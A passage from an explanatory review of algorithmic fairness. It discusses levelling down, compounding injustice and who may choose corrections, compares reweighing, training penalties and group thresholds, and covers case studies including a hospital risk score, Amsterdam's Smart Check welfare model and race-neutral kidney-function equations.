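| Effect on the lender, in earnings from good loans | loses 31 | gains 25 |

The second route is cheaper and no less accurate, but nobody in group B gets a loan, and five people in group A lose one they would have repaid. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down. They explain that it happens because developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a measure of equality. Changing the decisions based on the most uncertain predictions reduces accuracy least, so the most accurate way to satisfy the measure is often to approve some uncertain cases in one group and refuse some in the other.

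In Mittelstadt and colleagues' cancer example, levelling down would mean relabelling some white patients as low risk once the hospital had done all it could for Black patients. Doctors would miss more cancers in white patients without finding any more in Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that this harms people needlessly, shows a lack of equal concern and wastes a chance to fix the cause of the gap, such as poor data or unequal access to care. Their objection applies only to losses that benefit nobody else. Reserving half of 1,000 loans for group B may be unfair to group A, but it isn't levelling down in this sense, because group B gets the loans that group A loses.

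Strict egalitarians think equality is good in itself, so they think the ten refusals achieve something even if nobody benefits. They would have to say the same about abolishing public housing so that nobody has an advantage in getting it, an example Mittelstadt and colleagues take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Most egalitarians value other things too, and can say that levelling down is better in one respect but worse overall.

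Equality can also have good effects, such as less stigma or resentment. If a lender may favour group A only when it does the same for group B, it has a reason to extend the favour to group B. Five of the ten people refused in group A would have defaulted, so refusal might spare those five some harm. Mittelstadt and colleagues think levelling down needs evidence of such benefits, which developers rarely collect.

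They propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. If the lender had to approve at least 44.8 per cent of each group, eight more approvals in group B would be enough, and refusing people in group A would not help the lender comply. This removes the incentive to level down, but five or six of the eight new borrowers would default, so a minimum approval rate could still leave group B worse off. A minimum for the share of creditworthy applicants who get loans would be closer to what the lender owes them.

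### Compounding past injustice

Hellman (2024), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that we have a reason not to compound past injustices. As Eidelson explains the idea, people compound an injustice when they add to the harm it did to a victim and take the injustice or its effects as a reason for doing so. For example, if a history of child abuse predicts reoffending and a state therefore denies early release to a prisoner who was abused, the state compounds that injustice. Someone who opens a shop near a competitor weakened by a robbery also adds to the harm of the robbery, but compounds the injustice only if the competitor's weakness is one of their reasons for opening the shop.

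The argument gives the lender a reason not to count an applicant's low income against them if discrimination caused it, even when income predicts repayment accurately. Better data can help when past injustice has distorted the records, but not when it has lowered people's incomes. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, a report on a talk Hellman gave in 2020, contrasts this concern with the usual focus on inaccuracy, as in the COMPAS dispute.

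Eidelson doubts that compounding is a separate wrong, because we already have reason not to burden people who are badly off through no fault of their own, whether from injustice or bad luck. In the Copenhagen abstracts, Lippert-Rasmussen likewise prefers a duty not to make people who are unjustly badly off even worse off. The views differ when two loan applicants each earn $30,000, one because of discrimination and the other because of an illness. Hellman's principle gives the lender a special reason to help only the first, but the lender may be unable to tell which applicant that is.

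Eidelson also imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa whom an employer rejects because of a generalisation about Black candidates. She has suffered little past injustice that the employer could compound, yet the decision seems wrong in much the same way. Eidelson suggests that such decisions trouble us because they express acceptance of an unjust situation. Hellman replies that harmful patterns of inequality matter but do not fully explain our unease, because individual decision-makers also have reason to avoid compounding injustice. Other reasons can outweigh this one, so the principle does not determine how much the lender must give up.

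### Changing more than the model

Green thinks the usual debate focuses too narrowly on the moment of decision. If Black defendants would reoffend at a higher rate because of the conditions they live in, even a perfectly accurate risk score would send a larger share of them to jail. Under Green's alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", reformers first ask whether a gap reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, ordinary fairness measures may be enough. Otherwise, reformers should look for ways to reduce the differences that affect the decision, for example through education, welfare or affordable housing. They should also try to make an unfavourable decision less harmful, for example by detaining fewer people or supporting high-risk defendants. Only then should they ask whether an algorithm could help, perhaps by speeding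 up the clearing of old criminal records.

Green calls this an escape from the impossibility of fairness, but the theorems still apply as long as base rates differ. People running a support programme with too few places would still have to choose between measures of fairness. The choice would matter less, though, because a mistake would make someone lose a place on the programme rather than their freedom.

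*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) gives the example of Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company has driven up housing costs. After her landlord evicts her, she applies for a loan through the company's algorithm, which satisfies a fairness measure and gives her the maximum amount. The company boasts of its commitment to social justice, but Mandy is likely to fall into debt because she still cannot afford the rent. Kasirzadeh draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that injustice can result from many people pursuing their own goals within accepted rules. On Young's view, everyone who takes part shares responsibility for changing the result, and how much they should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise with others.

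This argument works best against a company that helped cause the problem and uses a fair algorithm to distract from it. It is less useful to a small lender that did not raise the rents and has to decide on Mandy's application by Friday.

### Not using the system

Narayanan, who wrote a textbook with Barocas and Hardt, argues that comparing groups can be the wrong way to judge a system that predicts risk. Even if ProPublica had found that COMPAS had equal error rates across races, it would still be questionable to jail people for crimes they might commit, and defendants of every race could object that the state was not treating them as responsible agents.

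Vendors of hiring software advertise bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether its software predicts job performance. In one test of a video-interview tool, digitally adding a bookshelf to the background raised a candidate's score. Software that picked people at random would have equal selection and error rates across groups, so it could pass a bias audit while making applicants perform for a machine for no reason.

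Dropping a system helps people only if what replaces it is better. Narayanan cites a simulation by Kleinberg and others in which an algorithm jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people than judges did, without increasing crime, and could also reduce racial disparities. If a court abandons such a tool, judges will jail some defendants whom the tool would have released. Mayson warns that rejecting algorithms does not remove the problem of prediction, since judges predict too.

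Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Narayanan reports that they concluded no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. If they are right, replacing the algorithm with a judge would not make the detentions legitimate. The case for dropping a system is therefore clearest when the system does not work or when the institution should not be making that kind of decision.

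### Who may choose a correction

In 2016, Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in certain neighbourhoods, and journalists found that a Black resident's chance of living in one was less than half that of a white resident. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but asks how far one company must make up for centuries of racial inequality, and who should decide.

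Firms know their own systems best, but they have an interest in corrections that cost them little. A regulator can hold competitors to the same rule, so that none loses business by complying, though it needs a mandate to decide how much the rest of the public should give up for a correction. Narayanan thinks such questions belong to democratic politics, and that scholars who favour redistribution need to persuade the public. But a majority may be content with an injustice to a minority. Green wants affected communities to have a central role, including in deciding whether to use an algorithm at all. In the Copenhagen abstracts, Otto Sahlgren examines procedures by which people who reasonably disagree about fairness can reach justified decisions.

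Whoever decides should probably compare specific policies rather than rank values in the abstract. Narayanan borrows this point from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials discover how they weigh competing values only by choosing between actual policies. Many people could say whether they prefer eight more approvals in group B or ten fewer in group A, though few could say how much accuracy they would give up for equality.

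### Tests of a legitimate correction

Despite their disagreements, these authors repeatedly apply a few tests. First, a correction should address the actual cause of the problem. Changing the threshold is a poor way to deal with a bad label, and changing the label does nothing about high rents. Second, the benefit should be large enough to justify the losses the correction imposes, which is difficult to show if most of the new borrowers will default. Third, a correction should do no needless harm. The ten refusals in group A fail this test unless they bring some benefit beyond a better ratio.

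To be open about a correction, developers should publish each group's rates before and after it. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that developers often report only the difference between groups, which hides whether anyone became worse off. A lender that announced a ratio of 80 per cent between two groups' approval rates could have reached it by approving more applicants from one group or fewer from the other. Narayanan adds that the public must be able to understand the goals built into a system, or its designers can add their own values unnoticed.

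Finally, people need a way to contest decisions about themselves. Narayanan points out that governments have repeatedly used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often relying on flawed data and offering no appeal. One such system in the Netherlands led to a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. Appeals are expensive because they require human staff, and institutions often adopt algorithms to avoid that expense. But some decisions will still be wrong after a correction equalises error rates, and the people affected need someone with the power to reverse them.

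## Experiments with methods of correcting a model

A lender that has decided to narrow a gap can correct its model at three points. Before training, it can change the records the model learns from. During training, it can change the algorithm's objective. After training, it can change how it turns scores into decisions. The main methods at all three points are group-aware, because the lender must know its past borrowers' groups. Only some also require it to know a new applicant's group, which matters because deciding cases by group invites a complaint of disparate treatment.

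### Before training: reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, imagine an employment bureau whose records show which candidates companies hired. The companies favoured white men for board-level jobs, so a model trained on the records will favour them too. One of the remedies they test, reweighing, keeps every record but makes some count for more than others. Each record gets the weight

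**weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)**

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have both this group and this label if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually have both. Suppose the lender has records of 2,000 past borrowers with the same make-up as its applicants. Half belong to each group, and half of all the borrowers repaid, so each combination would make up 25 per cent of the records if group and repayment were unrelated.

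| Past borrowers | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Group A, defaulted | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Group B, repaid | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Group B, defaulted | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |

In the weighted records, both groups repay half the time. The lender then trains its usual algorithm on them.

This does not guarantee equal decisions. Suppose the model's inputs sort people into the four types behind the lender's four-level score. If the inputs also reveal the group, applicants who used to score 50 per cent now score 40 if they are in group A and 60 if they are in group B. With the threshold still at 50, the lender refuses 60 more people from group A and approves nobody new from group B, which cuts the gap in selection rates from 12 points to six. If the inputs do not reveal the group, no score crosses the threshold, so every decision stays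 the same.

Kamiran and Calders had more success with two related methods. One changes the labels of borderline records, and the other duplicates some borderline records and drops others. Both reduced the gap substantially with little loss of accuracy. The lender can use any of these methods without knowing a new applicant's group, provided group is not one of the model's inputs.

### During training: a penalty on the gap

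Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, set a limit on the gap and look for the model that makes the fewest mistakes within it. For equal selection rates, the method works as follows:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way and measure the gap.
2. If the model approves too many people from group A, add a charge for approving anyone in that group and a discount for approving anyone in group B.
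3. Convert the charges into a weight and a label for each record, and train again.
4. Measure the gap, adjust the charges and repeat, until neither new charges nor a new model would change the result by more than a small amount.
5. Keep the models from all the rounds. For each applicant, pick one of them at random and use its decision.

In the loan example, if the model's inputs include the applicant's group, a charge has the same effect as moving the thresholds. If either kind of mistake carries a penalty of 1, a charge of 0.3 raises group A's threshold from 50 to 65 per cent and lowers group B's to 35. The lender now refuses the 60 people in group A who score 50. Once the charge exceeds 0.4, the lender also approves the 120 people in group B who score 30. If the lender uses each of these two models half the time, it approves 500 people from each group on average, and accuracy falls from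 80 to 78.8 per cent.

The algorithm needs to know each person's group only during training. If group is not an input to the final model, the model has to narrow the gap through other inputs. The method can handle equal selection rates or equal error rates, but not predictive parity or calibration, because those measures compare people who received the same prediction. A lender that dislikes random decisions can try a range of penalties and keep the best single model, though this may be less accurate or leave a slightly larger gap.

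### After training: group thresholds

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) presents a method that corrects decisions without changing the model. A lender using it calculates each group's true positive rate and false positive rate at every possible threshold. The lender then finds the pairs of rates that both groups can reach and chooses the pair that costs it least.

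Sometimes no useful pair of fixed thresholds gives both groups the same rates, and the lender has to choose some borrowers by lottery. Suppose it approves only people who score 90 per cent. It then lends to 75 per cent of group A's good borrowers and 12.5 per cent of its bad ones, compared with 56 and 4 per cent in group B. The lender can equalise the rates at 66.7 per cent for good borrowers and 11.1 per cent for bad ones. To do so, it approves a random eight in nine of the people in group A who score 90. In group B, it approves everyone who scores 90 and a random 44 per cent of those who score 50. This means refusing about 56 of group A's best applicants at random. A threshold of 50 for everyone would also equalise the rates, but the lender would make many more bad loans.

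Hardt and colleagues also propose a less demanding criterion, equal opportunity, which equalises only the true positive rate. If scores vary smoothly, two fixed thresholds can achieve it. Under the full criterion, the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict limits the lender's performance on every group, which gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions for that group.

| | Reweighing | Penalty in training | Group thresholds |
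|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Weight of past records | Cost of approving each group | Cut-off for each group |
| Extra training | One round | Many rounds | None |
| Needs a new applicant's group | No | No | Yes |
| Control over the remaining gap | Weak | Close | Close |

Ferrara adds that changing the data works with any type of model, while correcting during training typically gives the best balance between accuracy and fairness.

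### How the methods compare

Agarwal and colleagues compared all three approaches on four datasets: the incomes of 48,842 adults, reoffending among 7,918 defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS data, the bar exam results of 20,649 law students, and the occupations of 60,420 people in a Dutch census. They trained the models on a random three-quarters of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

Almost every method could remove much of the gap with little effect on accuracy. Reweighing often left a substantial gap. Group thresholds left no gap that the researchers could distinguish from zero, but they sometimes caused more mistakes than the training penalty did for a similar gap. The Dutch data were an exception, with the largest relative increase in errors. All the models in this comparison had the protected characteristic as an input, so a lender cannot use the results to judge how well the training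 penalty works for a model without that input.

Stronger evidence that corrections can be cheap comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programmes with too few places for everyone in need:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of jail in Johnson County, Kansas
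- safety inspections of rented housing in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 pupils at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador
- help for 1,000 classroom projects at risk of missing their target on a crowdfunding site (a hypothetical programme using real data).

The researchers set a separate threshold for each group to equalise the share of people in need whom each programme reached. Before the correction, the Kansas models reached white people in need at a rate about 50 per cent higher than other people in need, and gaps in El Salvador were as large as 250 per cent. The correction greatly reduced these gaps. It changed the share of chosen cases that were in need by no more than one percentage point in any of the four tasks.

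Rodolfa and colleagues chose the thresholds on one period and tested them on a later one, which is closer to real use than a random split. In Kansas, the gap between Black and white people closed consistently across periods. Results were less stable for Hispanic people, who made up about 11 per cent of the population studied. Picking the best model separately for each group made this worse, probably because a model can perform well on a small group by chance. When the researchers resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20 per cent, the disadvantage disappeared.

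Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the correction reduced accuracy so little because the programmes were small. Equalising the rates swaps people near the cut-off in one group for people near it in another. If only the highest-risk people get a place, those on either side of the cut-off are about equally likely to need it. They expect larger losses in programmes that reach further down the list, or where the inputs predict much less well for one group. A bank that approves half its applicants may therefore lose more accuracy than a county that picks 500 people.

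The choice of fairness measure matters too. A perfect model reaches everyone in need, so equalising the share of people in need reached in each group need not conflict with accuracy. When base rates differ between groups, a perfectly accurate model cannot select from each group at the same rate. Kamiran and Calders measure fairness by equal selection rates and describe a general trade-off with accuracy. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) searches for record weights instead of calculating them from a formula, and finds that their effectiveness depends on the fairness objective.

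Corrections can also have side effects that a single measure does not show. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites earlier research in which correcting for one protected characteristic widened the gap for another. It also cites a study of image recognition in which methods narrowed the gaps between groups by making performance worse for every group, a form of levelling down.

Equal rates for each characteristic can hide gaps where characteristics overlap. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of young men and of older women, but 40 per cent of young women and of older men. If the four groups are the same size, approval rates are 50 per cent for both sexes and both ages. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) extends constrained training to such cases. Its algorithm trains a model, searches for the subgroup with the worst gap, adds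 a limit on that gap and trains again. Often fewer than ten added limits are enough, although the number of possible subgroups grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. The paper's measures give little weight to very small subgroups, whose rates nobody can estimate reliably.

Most benchmarks also assume two groups and two outcomes, while real lenders may offer several credit tiers to people of many ethnicities. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, found that forcing such data into two categories distorts the measured gaps. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, report a lack of standard tools for evaluating methods that change the data, and offer one. Newer technology has not displaced the older methods either. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026)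 compares large language models with eight established corrections and concludes, as its title indicates, that the models are not a complete solution.

### Why equally accurate models differ

A lender may be able to narrow a gap without any of these methods, simply by training several models and choosing among them. Models with the same accuracy can make their mistakes about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. The effect on selection rates follows from a simple count:

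**number approved = number who would repay + false positives − false negatives**

In group B, the model approves 440 people: the 400 who should be approved, plus 120 wrongful approvals, minus 80 wrongful refusals. Another model that also made 200 mistakes could approve anywhere from 200 people, if all the mistakes were wrongful refusals, to 600, if they were all wrongful approvals. A model with only 20 mistakes could approve between 380 and 420, so a more accurate model leaves less choice over how many people to approve.

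*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that even different types of model, such as a linear formula and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), can be about equally accurate. Just retraining a single type can produce different models, because training involves chance, for instance in which records the algorithm uses or in what order.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much models trained on the same data differ. They used three datasets, about income, employment and mortgages, and three types of model, training 5,000 models on each sample of 3,000 people. The gap in selection rates often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than five. Choosing the model with the smallest gap therefore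 reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where it could lower accuracy by about five points.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Since US law can hold a firm liable for ignoring a less discriminatory alternative, firms want to know when they may stop looking for one. Hays and colleagues offer a rule. The firm first decides how much of a reduction in the gap would justify the expense of training one more model. After each model, it calculates an upper limit on the reduction it can expect from the next one. In the simplest version, it multiplies the smallest gap so far, which is the most any new model could remove, by an upper limit on the chance that the next model will have a smaller gap. This chance tends to shrink as the search goes on. The firm stops when the product falls below the reduction it chose at the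 start.

In the experiments, after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten, a new model narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. Following the rule generally meant training tens of models more than necessary. Each model cost only about $0.00004, but a bank with millions of records would pay more. It might also find less variety, because models trained on more data tend to resemble one another.

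The model that looks best on one set of data may not be best on another. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) divided each of two datasets into three parts. They trained models on the first part, picked the one with the smallest gap on the second, and tested it on the third. The table shows how the model picked from 100 differed, on average, from a typical model in the same search. "Utility" is the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate.

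| Data and model (retrained on new samples) | Change in gap | Change in utility | How often the chosen model was still best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, decision tree | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% |
| Adult income, logistic regression | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Adult income, random forest | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |
| German credit, decision tree | −0.2 points | −0.001 | 1% |
| German credit, logistic regression | −1.4 points | −0.006 | 2% |
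| German credit, random forest | −0.6 points | +0.003 | 1% |

All three reductions on the income data were statistically significant, but none on the much smaller German dataset were. There, the search picked the best model about as often as a random draw from 100 would. Even on the income data, it often passed over a model that later proved to have a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues conclude that punishing firms for considering and rejecting such a model may be a mistake, since firms that search honestly will regularly do this.

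### Formal limits on the search

Laufer and colleagues also examine three objections a firm might raise. One is that equal selection rates are incompatible with accuracy. They prove that this is true only above a certain level of accuracy. In the loan example, if both kinds of mistake matter equally, the most accurate rule with equal selection rates approves all 400 good borrowers in group B and 400 of the 600 in group A. It makes 200 mistakes about 2,000 people, so it is 90 per cent accurate. The lender's model is only 80 per cent accurate, so the lender cannot use the theorem to justify unequal selection rates. However, the ideal rule requires knowing in advance who will repay. The proof shows that a better model is mathematically possible, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one from the lender's data.

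A firm could also object that the search is too hard. Finding out whether any less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Laufer and colleagues consider this a weak defence, because a fast method can get as close as desired to the smallest possible gap. If the law requires an alternative to be better by some minimum amount, a firm that gets within that amount of the smallest gap is safe. The proof assumes that the firm knows the whole population's characteristics and chances of repayment, which no real firm does.

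The strongest objection is statistical. Someone suing the lender could propose a rule that approves everyone in the old records who repaid and everyone who has applied since. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, but it would be useless for future applicants. No purely numerical test on existing data can exclude every rule of this kind. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative by how one could reasonably expect it to perform in future, and leave some of that judgement to the courts.

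*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the related problem that data are limited and lenders see outcomes only for people they approved. It develops a statistical test of the hypothesis that no alternative exists. Its definition of an alternative is stricter than Laufer and colleagues' in one respect, because the new model must be at least as accurate for each group separately. A model that closed the gap by making worse predictions about group A would not qualify.

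### Estimating what a larger model could do

A rejected applicant who wants to prove that a better model exists rarely has the data or computing power to train one. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the behaviour of small models to estimate what a large one could achieve. The estimate takes the form of a frontier, which is the best predictive performance that models of a given size can reach at each level of the gap between groups. If the firm's model is far from the frontier, the firm could have reduced the gap without losing performance.

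The method relies on a scaling law, a formula for how performance changes with a model's size and the amount of training data. According to Cen and colleagues' formula, moving to a larger model shifts the whole frontier by a constant amount and leaves its shape unchanged. An auditor can therefore proceed in four steps:

1. Train several small models with different penalties on the gap in selection rates, and plot each one's performance against its gap.
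2. Trace the best results to find the frontier for small models, and repeat with other sizes if there is money to do so.
3. Use these results to estimate the formula's seven constants.
4. Put the firm's model size and amount of data into the formula, and measure how far its model is from the predicted frontier.

The firm would have to disclose the size of its model, the amount of training data, a small sample of that data and some test data, but not the model itself. Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough, but they recommend training more. The formula has seven constants to estimate, so seven results would leave none for checking whether it fits.

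The formula also assumes that group membership shifts everyone's chances uniformly and is unrelated to people's other characteristics, and that models of a given size learn different patterns equally well. Cen and colleagues tested it on 10,000 artificial records that kept the uniform shift but linked group membership to other characteristics. The predicted curves matched the results closely but imperfectly, and several sets of constants fitted about equally well. Cen and colleagues varied only model size, not the amount of data. Until someone tests the method on real decisions, it is better suited to persuading a judge to order more disclosure than to proving a case. Cen and colleagues also suggest using it to seek disclosure.

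### What benchmarks cannot show

Kamiran and Calders corrected only their training data and tested every model on unaltered records. This is standard practice, but in their example of an employment bureau, if companies wrongly rejected good candidates, a model that selects them is scored as less accurate. Some of the accuracy that corrections appear to lose may therefore be agreement with past prejudice. Similarly, the COMPAS data records arrests, so equalising error rates on it may not equalise mistakes about crimes.

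Hardt and colleagues prove that benchmarks of this kind also cannot show why a gap exists. They construct two cases in which scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution. In the first, the best score uses group membership, or something like a great-great-grandfather's profession, as a shortcut. In the second, it uses income, which affects repayment directly and differs between the groups. A correction would therefore get the same marks whether it removed a form of profiling or compensated for a real difference in income.

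Finally, a benchmark replays past cases, so it cannot show how people would respond to a corrected system. Loan officers may override it, and people who once expected a refusal may start to apply. Rodolfa and colleagues point out that fairness also depends on how officials act on a model's predictions. A four-month field trial in San Jose confirmed that their housing model could find dangerous buildings, but their evidence that the correction works comes from historical data.

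## Studies of systems in use and of their correction

Researchers have also studied systems that hospitals, cities and employers were using. In some cases the people in charge then changed the system, which shows the effects of a correction better than replaying old decisions can.

### Health care: cost as a label for need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use a commercial risk score to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores. The data were the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were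 in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting it. The score was close to calibrated as a prediction of cost. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so an auditor who compared the scores only with actual costs would have found little wrong.

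Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label, and looked at the top 3 per cent of scores from each.

| Label | Black share of top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
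| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The study's abstract gives a bigger increase, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, but that comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital would have to predict, so the table is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

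The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. In a test on existing data, this label reduced the excess illness among Black patients with a given score by 84 per cent. The researchers hoped to include the improvement in a later version. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* points out that a projection made before use cannot show who will enrol, because enrolment also depends on factors such as trust and language.

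Illness may not be the right target either, since extra help does not always benefit the sickest patients most. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, studied clinics in Washington State that ranked patients for a care management programme by risk of emergency visits and hospital stays. Some clinics switched to ranking high-risk patients by how much the programme was likely to reduce those visits. Only a fifth of top-priority patients were the same under both rankings. The clinics that switched had 92 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months than expected, a fall of about half. The reduction was 65 visits for Black patients and 106 for white patients, a difference within the margin of error.

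That is a very large effect, and there are reasons to doubt it. The researchers did not assign clinics at random, and all but one of the researchers work for the company that provides the programme. Only 31 per cent of patients engaged with the programme, and the reported reduction among those patients would account for about 64 of the 92 visits. Something other than the ranking may have differed between the clinics.

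When a label is wrong, even adding accurate data can make predictions worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on crime, the person living there has probably committed fewer crimes than the other and is less likely to commit another, but may be more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model trained on arrests will then improve its predictions of arrests but worsen its predictions of crime. The hospital's medical records made it possible to check the label against illness, but courts have no similar way to check arrests against crimes committed.

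### Welfare: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to remove a bias from Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, by reweighing its training data. Caseworkers there review applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit people's homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped that Smart Check would flag fewer people and be right more often. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs that did not include sex, nationality or age.

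The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data. The table gives the first version's results, from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
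| Wrongly flagged ÷ all who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests a bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Equalising this measure differs from equalising false positive rates, which are in the third row. In these data, about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each group, it would have met the city's standard, but it would have flagged 28 per cent of the Dutch applicants who did not need investigating and 37 per cent of the non-Dutch ones.

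By the city's measure, the first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. After the city reweighted the training records by nationality, most of that gap disappeared on the test data, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, states that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

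In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The first model had been more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants and men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the corrected model increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. In November 2023, the official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

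The city's own account is more favourable to the model. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. An inconclusive result is plausible for a pilot of this size. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 wrongly flagged men. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15 per cent of the time.

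If the model did flag too many people, a likely reason is the makeup of its training data. More than half of the training records were cases that deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people on welfare. Raising the threshold for flagging someone could have fixed the excess. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Bias remained after the city stopped the pilot, because it went back to its caseworkers. Its own tests had shown that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that going back was a decision too. The Participation Council, which included welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed the model since March 2022. It considered such profiling disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were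 fraudulent, an objection that reweighing could not address.

### Kidney medicine: removing race from a formula

Kidney function is hard to measure directly, so doctors estimate it from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product. For about two decades, the standard American equations raised the estimate for Black patients by 21 per cent in an early version and 16 per cent in a later one. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) traces the adjustment to the belief that Black people have more muscle on average.

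The estimate matters because people can start to build up time on the transplant waiting list only when it falls to about 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains. A 16 per cent increase raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to nearly 21, so the patient had to get sicker before waiting time began to count.

In 2021, a national task force recommended a kidney-function equation without race. The equation's designers also changed the weights on the other inputs. According to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*, deleting only the race term would have made the equation underestimate Black patients' kidney function more, because their creatinine levels are higher on average.

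*Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* applied the old and new equations to American survey data from 2017 and 2018. With the new equation, the share of Black adults with low estimated kidney function rose from 6.8 to 9.7 per cent, while the share of white adults fell from 8.5 to 6.4 per cent.

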